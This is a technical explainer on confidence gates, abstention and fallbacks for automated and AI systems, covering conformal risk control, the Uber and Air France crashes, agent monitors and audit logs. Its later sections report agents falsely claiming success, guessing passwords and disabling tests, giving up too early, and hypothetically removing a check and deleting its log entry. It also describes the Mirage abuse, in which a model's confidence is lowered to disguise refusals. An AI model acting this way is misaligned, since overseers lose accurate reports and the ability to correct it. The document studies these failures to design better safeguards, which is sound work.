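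| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. An operator who accepts an error rate of 15% can release seven outputs. An operator whose reviewers can handle only two cases in ten must release eight and accept an error rate of 25%. A score that ranks outputs better lowers the curve and improves both options.

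Even a perfect score has a limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that a gate must withhold:

minimum withheld = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the model's error rate without a gate, and α is the highest acceptable error rate among released outputs. The formula assumes the ideal case, in which every withheld output is wrong. For the ten outputs and a 10% target, it gives 0.3/0.9, or 33%. The actual gate must withhold 50%, because one wrong output scores above a right one.

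On a task of finding names in text, Kotte's largest model had an error rate of 24%, so it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to bring the error rate of the rest down to 10%. The smallest model would have to withhold at least 35.6%. This calculation takes a few minutes with a labeled sample and can show that a target is impractical before anyone builds the gate.

### Unequal effects across groups

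A risk–coverage curve for a whole population can hide what happens to groups within it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five image and text datasets. Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five. But on photographs of celebrities, it lowered accuracy for the group on which the model was already least accurate, because the model's confident answers about that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

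In another test, models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Releasing only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

These failures often come from shortcuts in the training data. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so the model may learn to detect the tube instead. It can then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

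A gate can also withhold more outputs from some groups than from others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify disparities. In an income-prediction test in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners still differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women after uncertainty-based abstention.

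The effect is not universal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined systems that predict students' answers and withhold about 20% of predictions. The share withheld was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The study suggests separate thresholds if an operator wants equal rates.

Other remedies change the model or the reason for abstaining. Jones and colleagues first trained models to perform about equally well on each group without gating, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a gate that also rejects decisions that look unfair. The gate nearly equalized error rates when the researchers let it reject more cases. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*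 (2026) proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction for a subgroup, so that a group does not lose service just because it is small.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) offers a useful test for any of these methods, which is that performance should improve for every group as coverage falls. Operators can apply it to hospitals or regions as well as demographic groups, but each group needs enough labeled cases, and small groups have few emergencies.

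### Conformal risk control

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on past cases may have done so by chance. Kotte found that rule-of-thumb thresholds exceeded their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced conformal risk control, which adds a margin to allow for chance. It works even when the score is badly calibrated, but the gate will have to block more outputs if the score ranks them poorly.

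For a gate on actions, the method has four steps:

1. Collect n past proposals that nobody used to train the model or its score, and label whether carrying out each one would do harm. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each proposal a risk score. The gate will execute proposals that score at or below a threshold τ, so here a higher threshold is more permissive.
3. Define the loss Lᵢ(τ) as 1 if proposal i is harmful and the gate would execute it, and 0 otherwise.
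4. Choose the highest τ that satisfies the formula below, where α is the budget for harm.

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the loss in the worst case, where the next, unseen proposal is harmful and executed. The average loss over all n + 1 proposals is therefore at most α, whatever the next one is. If the next proposal is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss equals that average.

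The designers chose τ without seeing the next proposal, so they assumed its loss would be 1, the worst case. Had they known the true loss, the formula would have allowed the same threshold or a higher one. Raising the threshold never reduces the loss, so the gate they built does no more expected harm than a gate set using the true loss, which meets the budget.

With 1,075 examples and a 5% budget, the number of harmful executions k must satisfy (k + 1)/1,076 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 52. A 1% budget needs at least 99 examples. With a smaller number n, the gate must block everything, because 1/(n + 1) exceeds 0.01 even if the gate would execute nothing harmful.

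The guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones closely enough that their order carries no information, a condition called exchangeability. A software update can break this condition, and so can an attacker who learns what the gate lets through. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The gate missed its target in 14 of them.

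The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. An operator who draws an unusually harmless calibration set may get a gate that exceeds its budget for as long as it runs.

### Harm among proposals and harm among actions

The budget in conformal risk control limits the share of all proposals that are both harmful and executed. A 5% budget allows 50 harmful executions per 1,000 proposals. If the gate executes only 200 of those 1,000, up to 50 of the 200, or 25%, may be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

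In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) distinguish the share of all problems that receive a wrong answer from the share of submitted answers that are wrong, and their results illustrate the difference. They calibrated a mathematics model to submit wrong answers on at most 6.5% of problems. On one hard test, calibration cut wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of problems. But the model submitted answers to only about 22% of them, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were still wrong.

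*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for gating AI agents on phones that limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed steps. But the paper says a 1% setting ensures "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That is a much stronger claim, because it limits harmful executions as a share of executed steps. It follows from the method's guarantee only if the gate executes every proposed step.

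*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides methods for limiting either the risk over all cases or the average risk per released case. Bai and Jin recommend the first when an operator has a fixed limit on total harm, and the second when each released case must be low-risk. A person deciding whether to trust a particular shutdown command needs the limit per released case.

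That limit is harder to guarantee because the error rate among released outputs can move in either direction as the threshold changes. In the table of ten outputs, releasing a seventh lowered the rate from 16.7% to 14.3%. The proof of conformal risk control relies on the loss moving in only one direction. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces this condition with a correction for how unstable the threshold is:

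error rate among released outputs ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out, and E[K] is its average. With 1,075 examples, a 5% target and E[K] = 2, the correction adds about 0.35 percentage points. A score that ranks cases poorly can make the threshold move much further.

Another solution is to require the gate to act often enough. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that a gate that never acts always meets a limit on harm among proposals. If the gate acts on at least 80% of cases and at most 5% of all cases lead to a wrong action, then at most 6.25% of its actions are wrong (0.05/0.80), and at least 75% of all cases get a correct action.

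The operator must also verify the action rate. Li subtracts a margin from the measured rate:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of cases checked and δ is the accepted chance of overstating the rate. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a measured rate of 84% supports a claim of at least 80%. The bound on the action rate holds with 95% confidence for this particular gate, but the limit on harm holds on average over calibration sets, so Li does not combine them into one level of confidence.

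Li tested conformal gates on security triage, where a language model must identify the attack technique behind an alert. In 65 of 72 configurations, wrong automated answers stayed within the target on all five random data splits. With a 5% target, the systems correctly handled 83.4% of alerts on average. Real triage would be harder, because the tests excluded normal traffic and each dataset had only two or three types of attack. In one early run, a conventional classifier met its target by never automating anything, though this did not happen again when Li retrained it.

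Some newer methods certify more of these quantities together. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) limits risk among accepted cases in two stages. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies that risk together with the acceptance rate and a measure of usefulness.

### CORA's test on phone agents

CORA gates AI agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed step, and conformal risk control sets the threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold, another model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider. Both models receive the user's original goal separately from the text on the screen, so that a malicious pop-up is less likely to replace that goal.

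Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 tasks with potentially harmful steps, such as payments and permission grants, and 150 benign tasks. They compared it with AutoGLM, an ungated phone agent, and with AutoGLM behind hand-written rules that block a step if the agent's reasoning or action contains phrases such as "wire transfer" or "gift card". The results on the harmful tasks were:

| Measure | AutoGLM without a gate | AutoGLM with keyword rules | CORA |
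|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.58% | 24.37% | 4.37% |
| Goal achievement | 44.4% | 47.5% | 79.8% |
| Over-intervention | 1.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% |
| Harm among executed steps | 6.42% | 22.59% | 5.34% |

On benign tasks, CORA's over-intervention rate was only 0.42%.

The names of these measures are misleading. The paper's appendix defines "goal achievement" as the share of steps executed, whether or not the agent finished the task, and "over-intervention" as the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, whether or not they needed it. By these definitions, CORA executed many more steps than the ungated agent and did slightly more harm in total, but slightly less per executed step.

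Even that reading is uncertain, because the figures do not fit the definitions. Harm among executed steps should equal the harm rate divided by the share of steps executed. For CORA this gives 5.5%, close to the reported 5.34%, but for the ungated agent it gives 8.1%, not the reported 6.42%. The ungated agent is also reported to execute only 44% of its steps, though an agent without a gate should execute all of them.

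The harm rate rose almost sevenfold with the keyword rules, even though rules that only block steps cannot increase harm if the agent proposes the same steps. Feng and colleagues say that hand-written triggers fail to generalize across complex screens, which could explain why the rules prevented little harm but not why harm increased. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence against keyword rules and for CORA.

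A separate test of the threshold on 1,075 steps is easier to interpret. With fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, the gate let 85.8% to 89.0% of the steps run, and 0.56% to 1.86% of all steps were both harmful and executed. With a 5% budget, conformal risk control set the threshold at 0.952, which increased the share of steps executed to 89.95% and the share that were both harmful and executed to 2.42%. The method selects the most permissive threshold within the budget, so it can make a cautious gate less safe. Here it let less than one percentage point more of the steps run than a fixed threshold of 0.9 did.

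When Feng and colleagues tested the Diagnostician with the same threshold, also on 1,075 steps, the system executed 93.30% of them and the harmful share was 5.67%, above the budget. If the steps were the same in both tests, the system executed 36 more of them, and 35 of those were harmful. The Diagnostician probably returned some blocked steps for execution, and the guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold. If a later check can override a gate, engineers need to calibrate the two together.

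On 20 ordinary phone tasks, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM, which had no gate, completed six. This suggests the gate did not badly damage the agent's usefulness, but a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Separate budgets for parts of an action

An overall budget can hide concentrated harm even when all actions look alike. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, the structured commands an AI agent uses to send an email or make a payment. A tool call has several fields. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never change the recipient.

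Recipients, payment accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields in the tests. If a gate limits violations to 1% of all fields and every violation falls on a target, about 8% of targets (0.01/0.12) could be compromised. On one benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall limit let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but these included every target field that had been attacked. Similarly, if a group of people makes up 12% of a gate's cases and all the violations fall on that group, a 1% overall limit allows violations in about 8% of the group's cases.

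Rahman and colleagues instead give each type of field its own threshold and budget. A type with n calibration examples cannot have a budget below 1/(n + 1). The calibration sets had 145 to 531 target fields, enough for a 1% budget, but at most 22 fields for credentials such as passwords, which is far too few. The method therefore pools such rare fields with other high-risk ones.

With separate budgets, the gate let violations through in at most 0.3% of target fields across six models, but it retained only 9.4% to 14.9% of the agents' useful work. Methods with a single threshold retained up to 43% but let violations through in up to 21.2% of target fields. The risk score in this comparison could also use the attacker's text, which a real detector could not identify in advance. A practical gate would therefore probably have to block more to meet the same budget.

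### Guarantees for continuous operation

Calibrating the threshold only once is risky for a system that runs for months while its model and users change. A common response is to adjust the threshold after each outcome, tightening it after errors and loosening it otherwise. Kotte found that this helped with gradual change, cutting the rate of missed targets from 60% to 4% in one test. But at all seven adjustment speeds, it failed on the same 14 of 16 transfers between datasets as the fixed threshold. A stricter monitor did not certify any threshold on the 16 transfers, which is safer when the model is not good enough for the target.

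*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a monitor for a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check for errors such as wrong dosages. The hospital retrains its model every week and cannot wait for a quarterly average to reveal a cluster of failures.

The monitor keeps a tally for each of 15 possible thresholds. Each tally starts at 1 and works like a series of bets that the threshold is safe. With a fixed bet of 0.5 and a 5% limit, an answer that scores within the threshold and passes the check multiplies the tally by 1.025. A failure multiplies it by 0.525, and an answer outside the threshold leaves it unchanged. If the threshold is unsafe, the chance that its tally ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks at the tally.

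The tally needs 122 passes in a row to reach 20, and one failure cancels about 26 passes. Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the required tally above 20. The monitor withholds everything until a threshold qualifies, then uses the most permissive one that has qualified.

In simulations and live retraining tests, this was the only one of ten methods that kept its guarantee and still released answers in every setting. The guarantee allows an extra margin above the 5% limit, and this margin shrinks as the method releases more answers. It also assumes that riskier scores mean more failures and that the model changes only gradually between adjustments.

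The monitor also needs a verdict on every proposed output, and its guarantee covers only errors the automatic check can detect. Rules can check a dosage immediately, but after an emergency shutdown there may be no way to find out whether the plant would have overheated.

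## What the system does when the gate closes

Designers must choose both the threshold at which the gate closes and a fallback, which is what the system does instead of releasing the output. The fallback can be to do nothing, but in an emergency that can be the most dangerous option.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Fairly safe when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrade the output | The milder output still reaches someone who can act | People ignore the milder output |
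| Hold it for approval | The danger grows slowly and a reviewer is on duty | The emergency is over before anyone answers |
| Ask for better data | A new reading takes little time | The source is broken, so new readings are bad too |
| Pass the case to a stronger model | The first model lacked skill | Both models rely on the same bad input |
| Pass the case to a human | The person is alert, informed and has time | The person is surprised or distracted |
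| Move to a physically safe state | Such a state exists and is easy to reach | The move itself does harm |
| Stop | Unfinished work does no harm | The danger continues |

The right fallback depends on the system's surroundings as much as on the output. A train can usually stop on the track, but a plane at cruising altitude can't quickly reach a safe state. A system can also combine fallbacks, for instance by sending a mild warning at once while a reviewer considers the severe one. If the system can replace a bad value with a known-good one, it may not need a fallback.

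*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) gives an example of a simple policy in which the gate allows outputs that score as safe, blocks those that score as unsafe, and sends uncertain ones for review. An output is uncertain if the scoring model is unsure or if reviewers have checked too few similar cases. In the paper's example, a patient reports a possible side effect, and a hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply about whether to keep taking the medicine. The gate holds the draft because the hospital has verified little advice of this kind. Holding the draft works if a clinician can reply soon, but if the side effect might be a severe allergic reaction, the patient also needs an immediate message to seek urgent care.

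### The braking delay in Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a gate on the car's emergency braking.

The gate applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise,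 it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, but the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44–45 mph | The classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each change erased her tracking history |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognized an emergency and the delay began |
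| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

The NTSB named the operator's distraction, not the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed.

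A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the delay began, and that it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph if the software had started braking immediately. The software limited how quickly deceleration could change, so the braking would have built up slowly. With the looser limit that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph by the same estimate.

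A milder response, started earlier, could have achieved more. The classification was already switching back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact. Braking gently from then on, at 2 m/s², would have brought the car to the point of impact almost a second later and at about 24 mph. The drawback is that the car would sometimes slow down needlessly when the classification was uncertain.

Uber had also weakened the other safeguards by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and switching off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Tests cited by the NTSB suggest that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact. The investigators accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but they concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on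 public roads more dangerous.

Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and turned Volvo's system back on. It also restored the second operator and installed a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation, the newer software detected the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. This is weak evidence that false alarms wouldn't increase at 45 mph, where needless hard braking is more dangerous.

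### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, describes what followed.

The aircraft's computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The surprised pilots made large control inputs, including a sharp one that raised the nose. Within a minute, the plane had left its safe flight range. It stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

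Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, because an autopilot that follows a false airspeed can endanger the plane. The handover was weaker, because the pilots got no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the two copilots at the controls had not trained in flight for this fault at high altitude. They noticed the loss of airspeed readings but never started the procedure for it. According to BEA, they probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most, but by then the plane was in serious trouble.

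The stall warning also had a data-quality gate. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. In a deep stall, the alarm could therefore go silent when the danger was greatest. If a pilot then correctly lowered the nose and gained speed, the warning could start again, making the correction seem like a mistake. At one point the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

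Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of Pitot probe, and the first Air France plane had received the new model two days before the crash. BEA recommended training in manual flying at high altitude and in coping with surprise, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. Its report also lists later changes at Air France to equipment, maintenance, reference systems and crew training.

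### Leaving safe mode

Another problem on Flight 447 was that the flight directors, crossbars on the pilots' displays that suggest control inputs, disappeared and returned several times, sometimes in a different mode. BEA recommended reviewing when the crew should have to switch them back on. Requiring the crew to do so would match how the autopilot works and prompt them to check that the guidance made sense.

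Any system with a safe mode can switch rapidly in and out of it if it enters and leaves at the same threshold. Suppose it enters when a data-quality score falls below 0.60 and leaves when the score returns to 0.60. Scores of 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59, 0.63 and 0.57 would make it switch five times. If it could leave only at 0.80, it would switch once. Engineers call this gap between the entry and exit thresholds hysteresis.

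Requiring a minimum time or a run of good readings before the gate reopens gives further protection. If a broken feed passes its check 30% of the time at random, a rule that needs one pass will often reopen the gate too early. The chance that any given five checks all pass is only 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%. Like other persistence rules, these requirements do not help against a stuck feed.

Waiting also keeps the system in safe mode longer. With one check per minute, the gate opens about four minutes later than it would after a single pass. The delay hardly matters if safe mode only postpones a database cleanup, but if it silences a fire alarm, the designer may prefer a shorter wait or a safe mode that still sends milder warnings.

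A strict exit rule keeps the system in safe mode until a human resets it. This suits faults that may return or that nobody has explained yet. The revised Boeing 737 MAX software is even stricter and keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight. A human reset fails if nobody is on duty, and operators who face many resets may approve them by habit. One compromise is to let the system recover automatically after a short outage but require a human reset after, say, the third outage in a day.

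When the gate reopens, the system should recalculate any outputs it held, because a shutdown command from 20 minutes ago may be based on conditions that no longer exist.

### Stopping an AI agent or handing over its task

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of stopping, which often looks like the cautious choice for an AI agent. The study tested an agent that operates a desktop computer on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71, and in 64 of the failures it ended by claiming success.

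CURA is a monitor outside the agent that looks for signs of trouble, such as unusually long outputs, unexpected screens and phrases like "not working". It combines them into a score Sₜ for each step and keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

An ordinary step, with a score near 0, lowers the total by 0.5, so the effect of a single odd step soon fades. If a series of odd steps each score 2, the total grows by 1.5 per step and passes the alarm threshold of 16.97 after 12 steps. The alarm went off in 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful ones. The researchers set the threshold using a statistical test on successful runs, to keep false alarms below 10%.

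They tested stopping with a slightly lower threshold, set to raise false alarms in 10% of the successful runs. Stopping at the alarm saved 28% of the agent's output but cut fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. It ended about 29 runs that would have succeeded and 35 that would have failed. Ignoring the saved computing, stopping is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong result does at least 0.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of bank transfers but not of drafting slides.

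Kumar and colleagues instead favor handing over to a stronger model. When the alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 inspected the work and either gave a short correction or ordered a new plan. On 70 of the failed tasks, this setup called the stronger model 38 times and solved 23 tasks. The alarm also flagged 46 tasks the agent had originally solved, and eight of those failed when the researchers reran them with the stronger model's help. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305, or 84.5% of all tasks.

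This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of handing over. The handover test used a more sensitive alarm, set for at most 20% false alarms, and added a stronger model, while the stopping test added nothing. Some failed tasks may also have succeeded just because they got a second attempt. The direction of the result still makes sense, because a false alarm usually does less harm when it leads to a second look than when it ends the task.

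CURA is best at detecting failures in which an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% setting, it detected 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on document tasks, where the agent often finished quickly and was confidently wrong. Its false-alarm rate tripled with a different planning model, so operators would need to set the threshold again after changing models.

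### A budget for handing over

The system in *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small model and compares the model's internal activations with those from its past successes and failures. If they look too much like past failures, Claude Opus 5 takes over, either at the start or during the task. Wang, Oh and colleagues chose thresholds to hand over a planned share of tasks, because a stronger model costs more and human reviewers have limited time.

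If the total budget is p and the first check hands over a share p₀, the later checks should hand over this share of the remaining tasks:

p₁ = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If the budget allows 50% of tasks to be handed over and 20% are handed over at the start, the system can hand over 37.5% of the remaining tasks later (p₁ = 0.30/0.80). The system sets its thresholds using past tasks, so the actual share can differ. An unusually hard day would bring more handovers than planned. Because the budget limits workload rather than harm, raising the threshold to stay within it would then leave more failures with the small model.

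The small model also keeps watching after the handover. Every three steps, it works out what it would do next, and if its activations suggest trouble, the system discards the stronger model's pending action and asks it to think again. The results with one small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, show the effect of each part:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37.4% | – |
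| Random handover of 64% of tasks | 61.7% | $0.38 |
| LEASH without checks after handover | 67.9% | $0.41 |
| Full LEASH, handing over 64% of tasks | 73.7% | $0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 throughout | 72.9% | $0.51 |

Full LEASH beat random handover by 12 percentage points, but nearly half of that lead came from the checks after handover rather than from choosing the right tasks to hand over. The evidence for those checks is limited. On the 31 tasks where they intervened, 64.5% succeeded, compared with 48.4% without them, a difference of five tasks. Wang and colleagues also caution that their experiment does not isolate the effect of the interventions.

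### Giving agents a way to ask for help

A handover can start with an outside monitor or with a request from the agent itself. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and then sabotaged the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. Some faults needed outside help, while others cleared after a retry. Each agent had up to 80 steps. The researchers marked when the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. For faults that needed help, this took seven or eight steps on average.

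They ran each task with and without a tool for escalating to a human. The results for faults that needed outside help were:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Calls after the agent had enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with unsafe requests after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling the tests that the repair had to pass. Agents without the tool could already end a task honestly by marking the result as unverified. But the tool came with instructions to use it, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the tool rather than the instructions.

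The tool also led some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success on faults that clear on retry fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A gate could reduce this by refusing a handover until the agent has retried a set number of times, at least where retrying does no harm.

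Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. Chen and colleagues added a rule-based monitor that reminded this model of the evidence when a known pattern appeared, such as a refused edit to a file owned by the system administrator. On a separate set of tasks, handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. These repairs depended on a script that fixed the environment as soon as the agent asked. A human would take longer and might need to ask questions, since about a third of the requests in the main experiment did not fully describe the agent's progress.

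### Forcing a gate shut

An attacker who cannot trigger a false alarm may still be able to suppress a true one by cutting off, delaying or corrupting a data feed until the gate closes and the system enters safe mode. Hard rules are especially vulnerable because one bad input out of 20 is enough to close the gate. Checking where data came from stops the system from acting on forged data, but it does not solve this problem because the attacker may want the data to be rejected.

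The best defense is to ensure that no single feed can close the gate. With three independent sources and a two-of-three rule, the system keeps working when one fails. A basic alarm with its own sensor and power supply can also stay active in safe mode. The system should alert a person when the gate closes, especially if several feeds fail together or the gate stays shut unusually long. Those alerts need limits, because an attacker who closes the gate every hour could cause alarm fatigue.

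An operator can also abuse a gate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2025) considers an institution that wants to refuse service to certain people without admitting it. The institution trains its model to report low confidence for those people, so the model abstains and the refusal looks like caution. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that summarizes the work, calls this attack Mirage.

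The proposed check has two parts. First, an auditor tests the model's calibration on a reference dataset. If the model is right 90% of the time on a group of applicants but reports only 60% confidence, something is lowering its scores. Second, the institution supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the scores came from the deployed model without revealing the model. Otherwise, the institution could show the auditor calibrated scores and use different ones for customers.

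According to the thesis, the check effectively prevents this misuse. The check can work only if the reference dataset includes enough people like those the institution is targeting, and small groups are the easiest to leave out. Low confidence can also come from honest mistakes in training, so a gap between confidence and accuracy is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

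## Audit logs and the human supervisor

An audit log records every proposed output, including those no person saw, along with whether the gate stopped it and why. The gate's operator needs this record to find out whether the gate stops the wrong cases. Investigators read it after an accident, and engineers use it to adjust the gate.

### What a log entry should hold

The entry below is invented. It continues the earlier chemical plant example on costs, in which the system needs 95% confidence to shut the plant down by itself while a reviewer is on duty.

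| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed output | Shut down reactor 2 (14:02:10) |
| Evidence | Readings from temperature sensors A and B at 14:02:08, with a hash of each record |
| Checks | Freshness: pass. Range: pass. Agreement between sensors: pass |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, with 0.95 needed for release |
| Verdict | Held for review |
| Human decision | Approved by the shift supervisor at 14:03:40 because the pressure was rising too |
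| Execution | Command sent at 14:03:41, failed because a valve did not respond |

The evidence field must identify the exact data the system used, because the database may contain corrected readings by the time anyone investigates. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate for AI agents that arrange hospital discharges and referrals. The gate stores a hash of the patient's data as they were before the agent made its proposal. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a hash, so the hospital must keep a copy as well. The gate also records the version of each rule and of its own software, so that an auditor can rerun the decision.

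A good log entry also lists the alternatives, which give a reviewer more to work with than the word "rejected" alone. In ClinGuard's worked example, an agent proposes a referral to a nursing facility, and the gate returns it because a required screening form is missing. The entry lists two facilities. One was closest to the patient's family, but nobody had verified what care it could provide. The other could give intravenous antibiotics but was outside the insurance network.

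An audit log needs separate fields for the human's decision and its execution. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system that responds to security alerts on educational networks. An administrator may approve blocking an address, and the firewall may then fail to block it. With a single status field, a reviewer could mistake the failed block for a rejected request, or the approval for a successful block. If the system crashes during an action, it checks the firewall after restarting. If it cannot tell whether the action took effect, it leaves the case to a person instead of repeating the action. The system passed both recovery tests, but only in a laboratory.

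### Protecting the log and the gate

Anyone who can alter the log undetected can hide a mistake. A hash chain makes this harder by storing in each new entry a hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and they would have to recalculate every later entry to hide the change. Checking the chain is fast. ClinGuard's software verified 100,000 entries in 0.66 seconds.

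An administrator with full access could still rebuild the whole chain or delete its latest entries. Wu and colleagues therefore call for a digital signature on each entry, write-once storage, a read-only copy for oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside party. An outsider who holds last week's hash can tell if someone has since changed the entries it covers.

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that the system never logged. To prevent missing entries, ClinGuard authorizes no action when it cannot write to the log. This rule is reasonable for referrals, but if the log fails, an alarm gate should still release the alarm and write the entry to a backup.

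The system that the gate checks must not be able to edit the gate or the log. An AI agent with such access might remove a check because the check keeps interrupting its task, then delete the log entry that records the change. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software that may make its own rules stricter but needs a human to loosen them. Human decisions go into the same hash-chained log as the software's.

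Soni's rule suits gates on actions, but a stricter gate on alarms suppresses more of them, so a system free to tighten its own rules could raise fewer and fewer alarms. A human should approve any change to an alarm gate, whether it tightens or loosens the gate.

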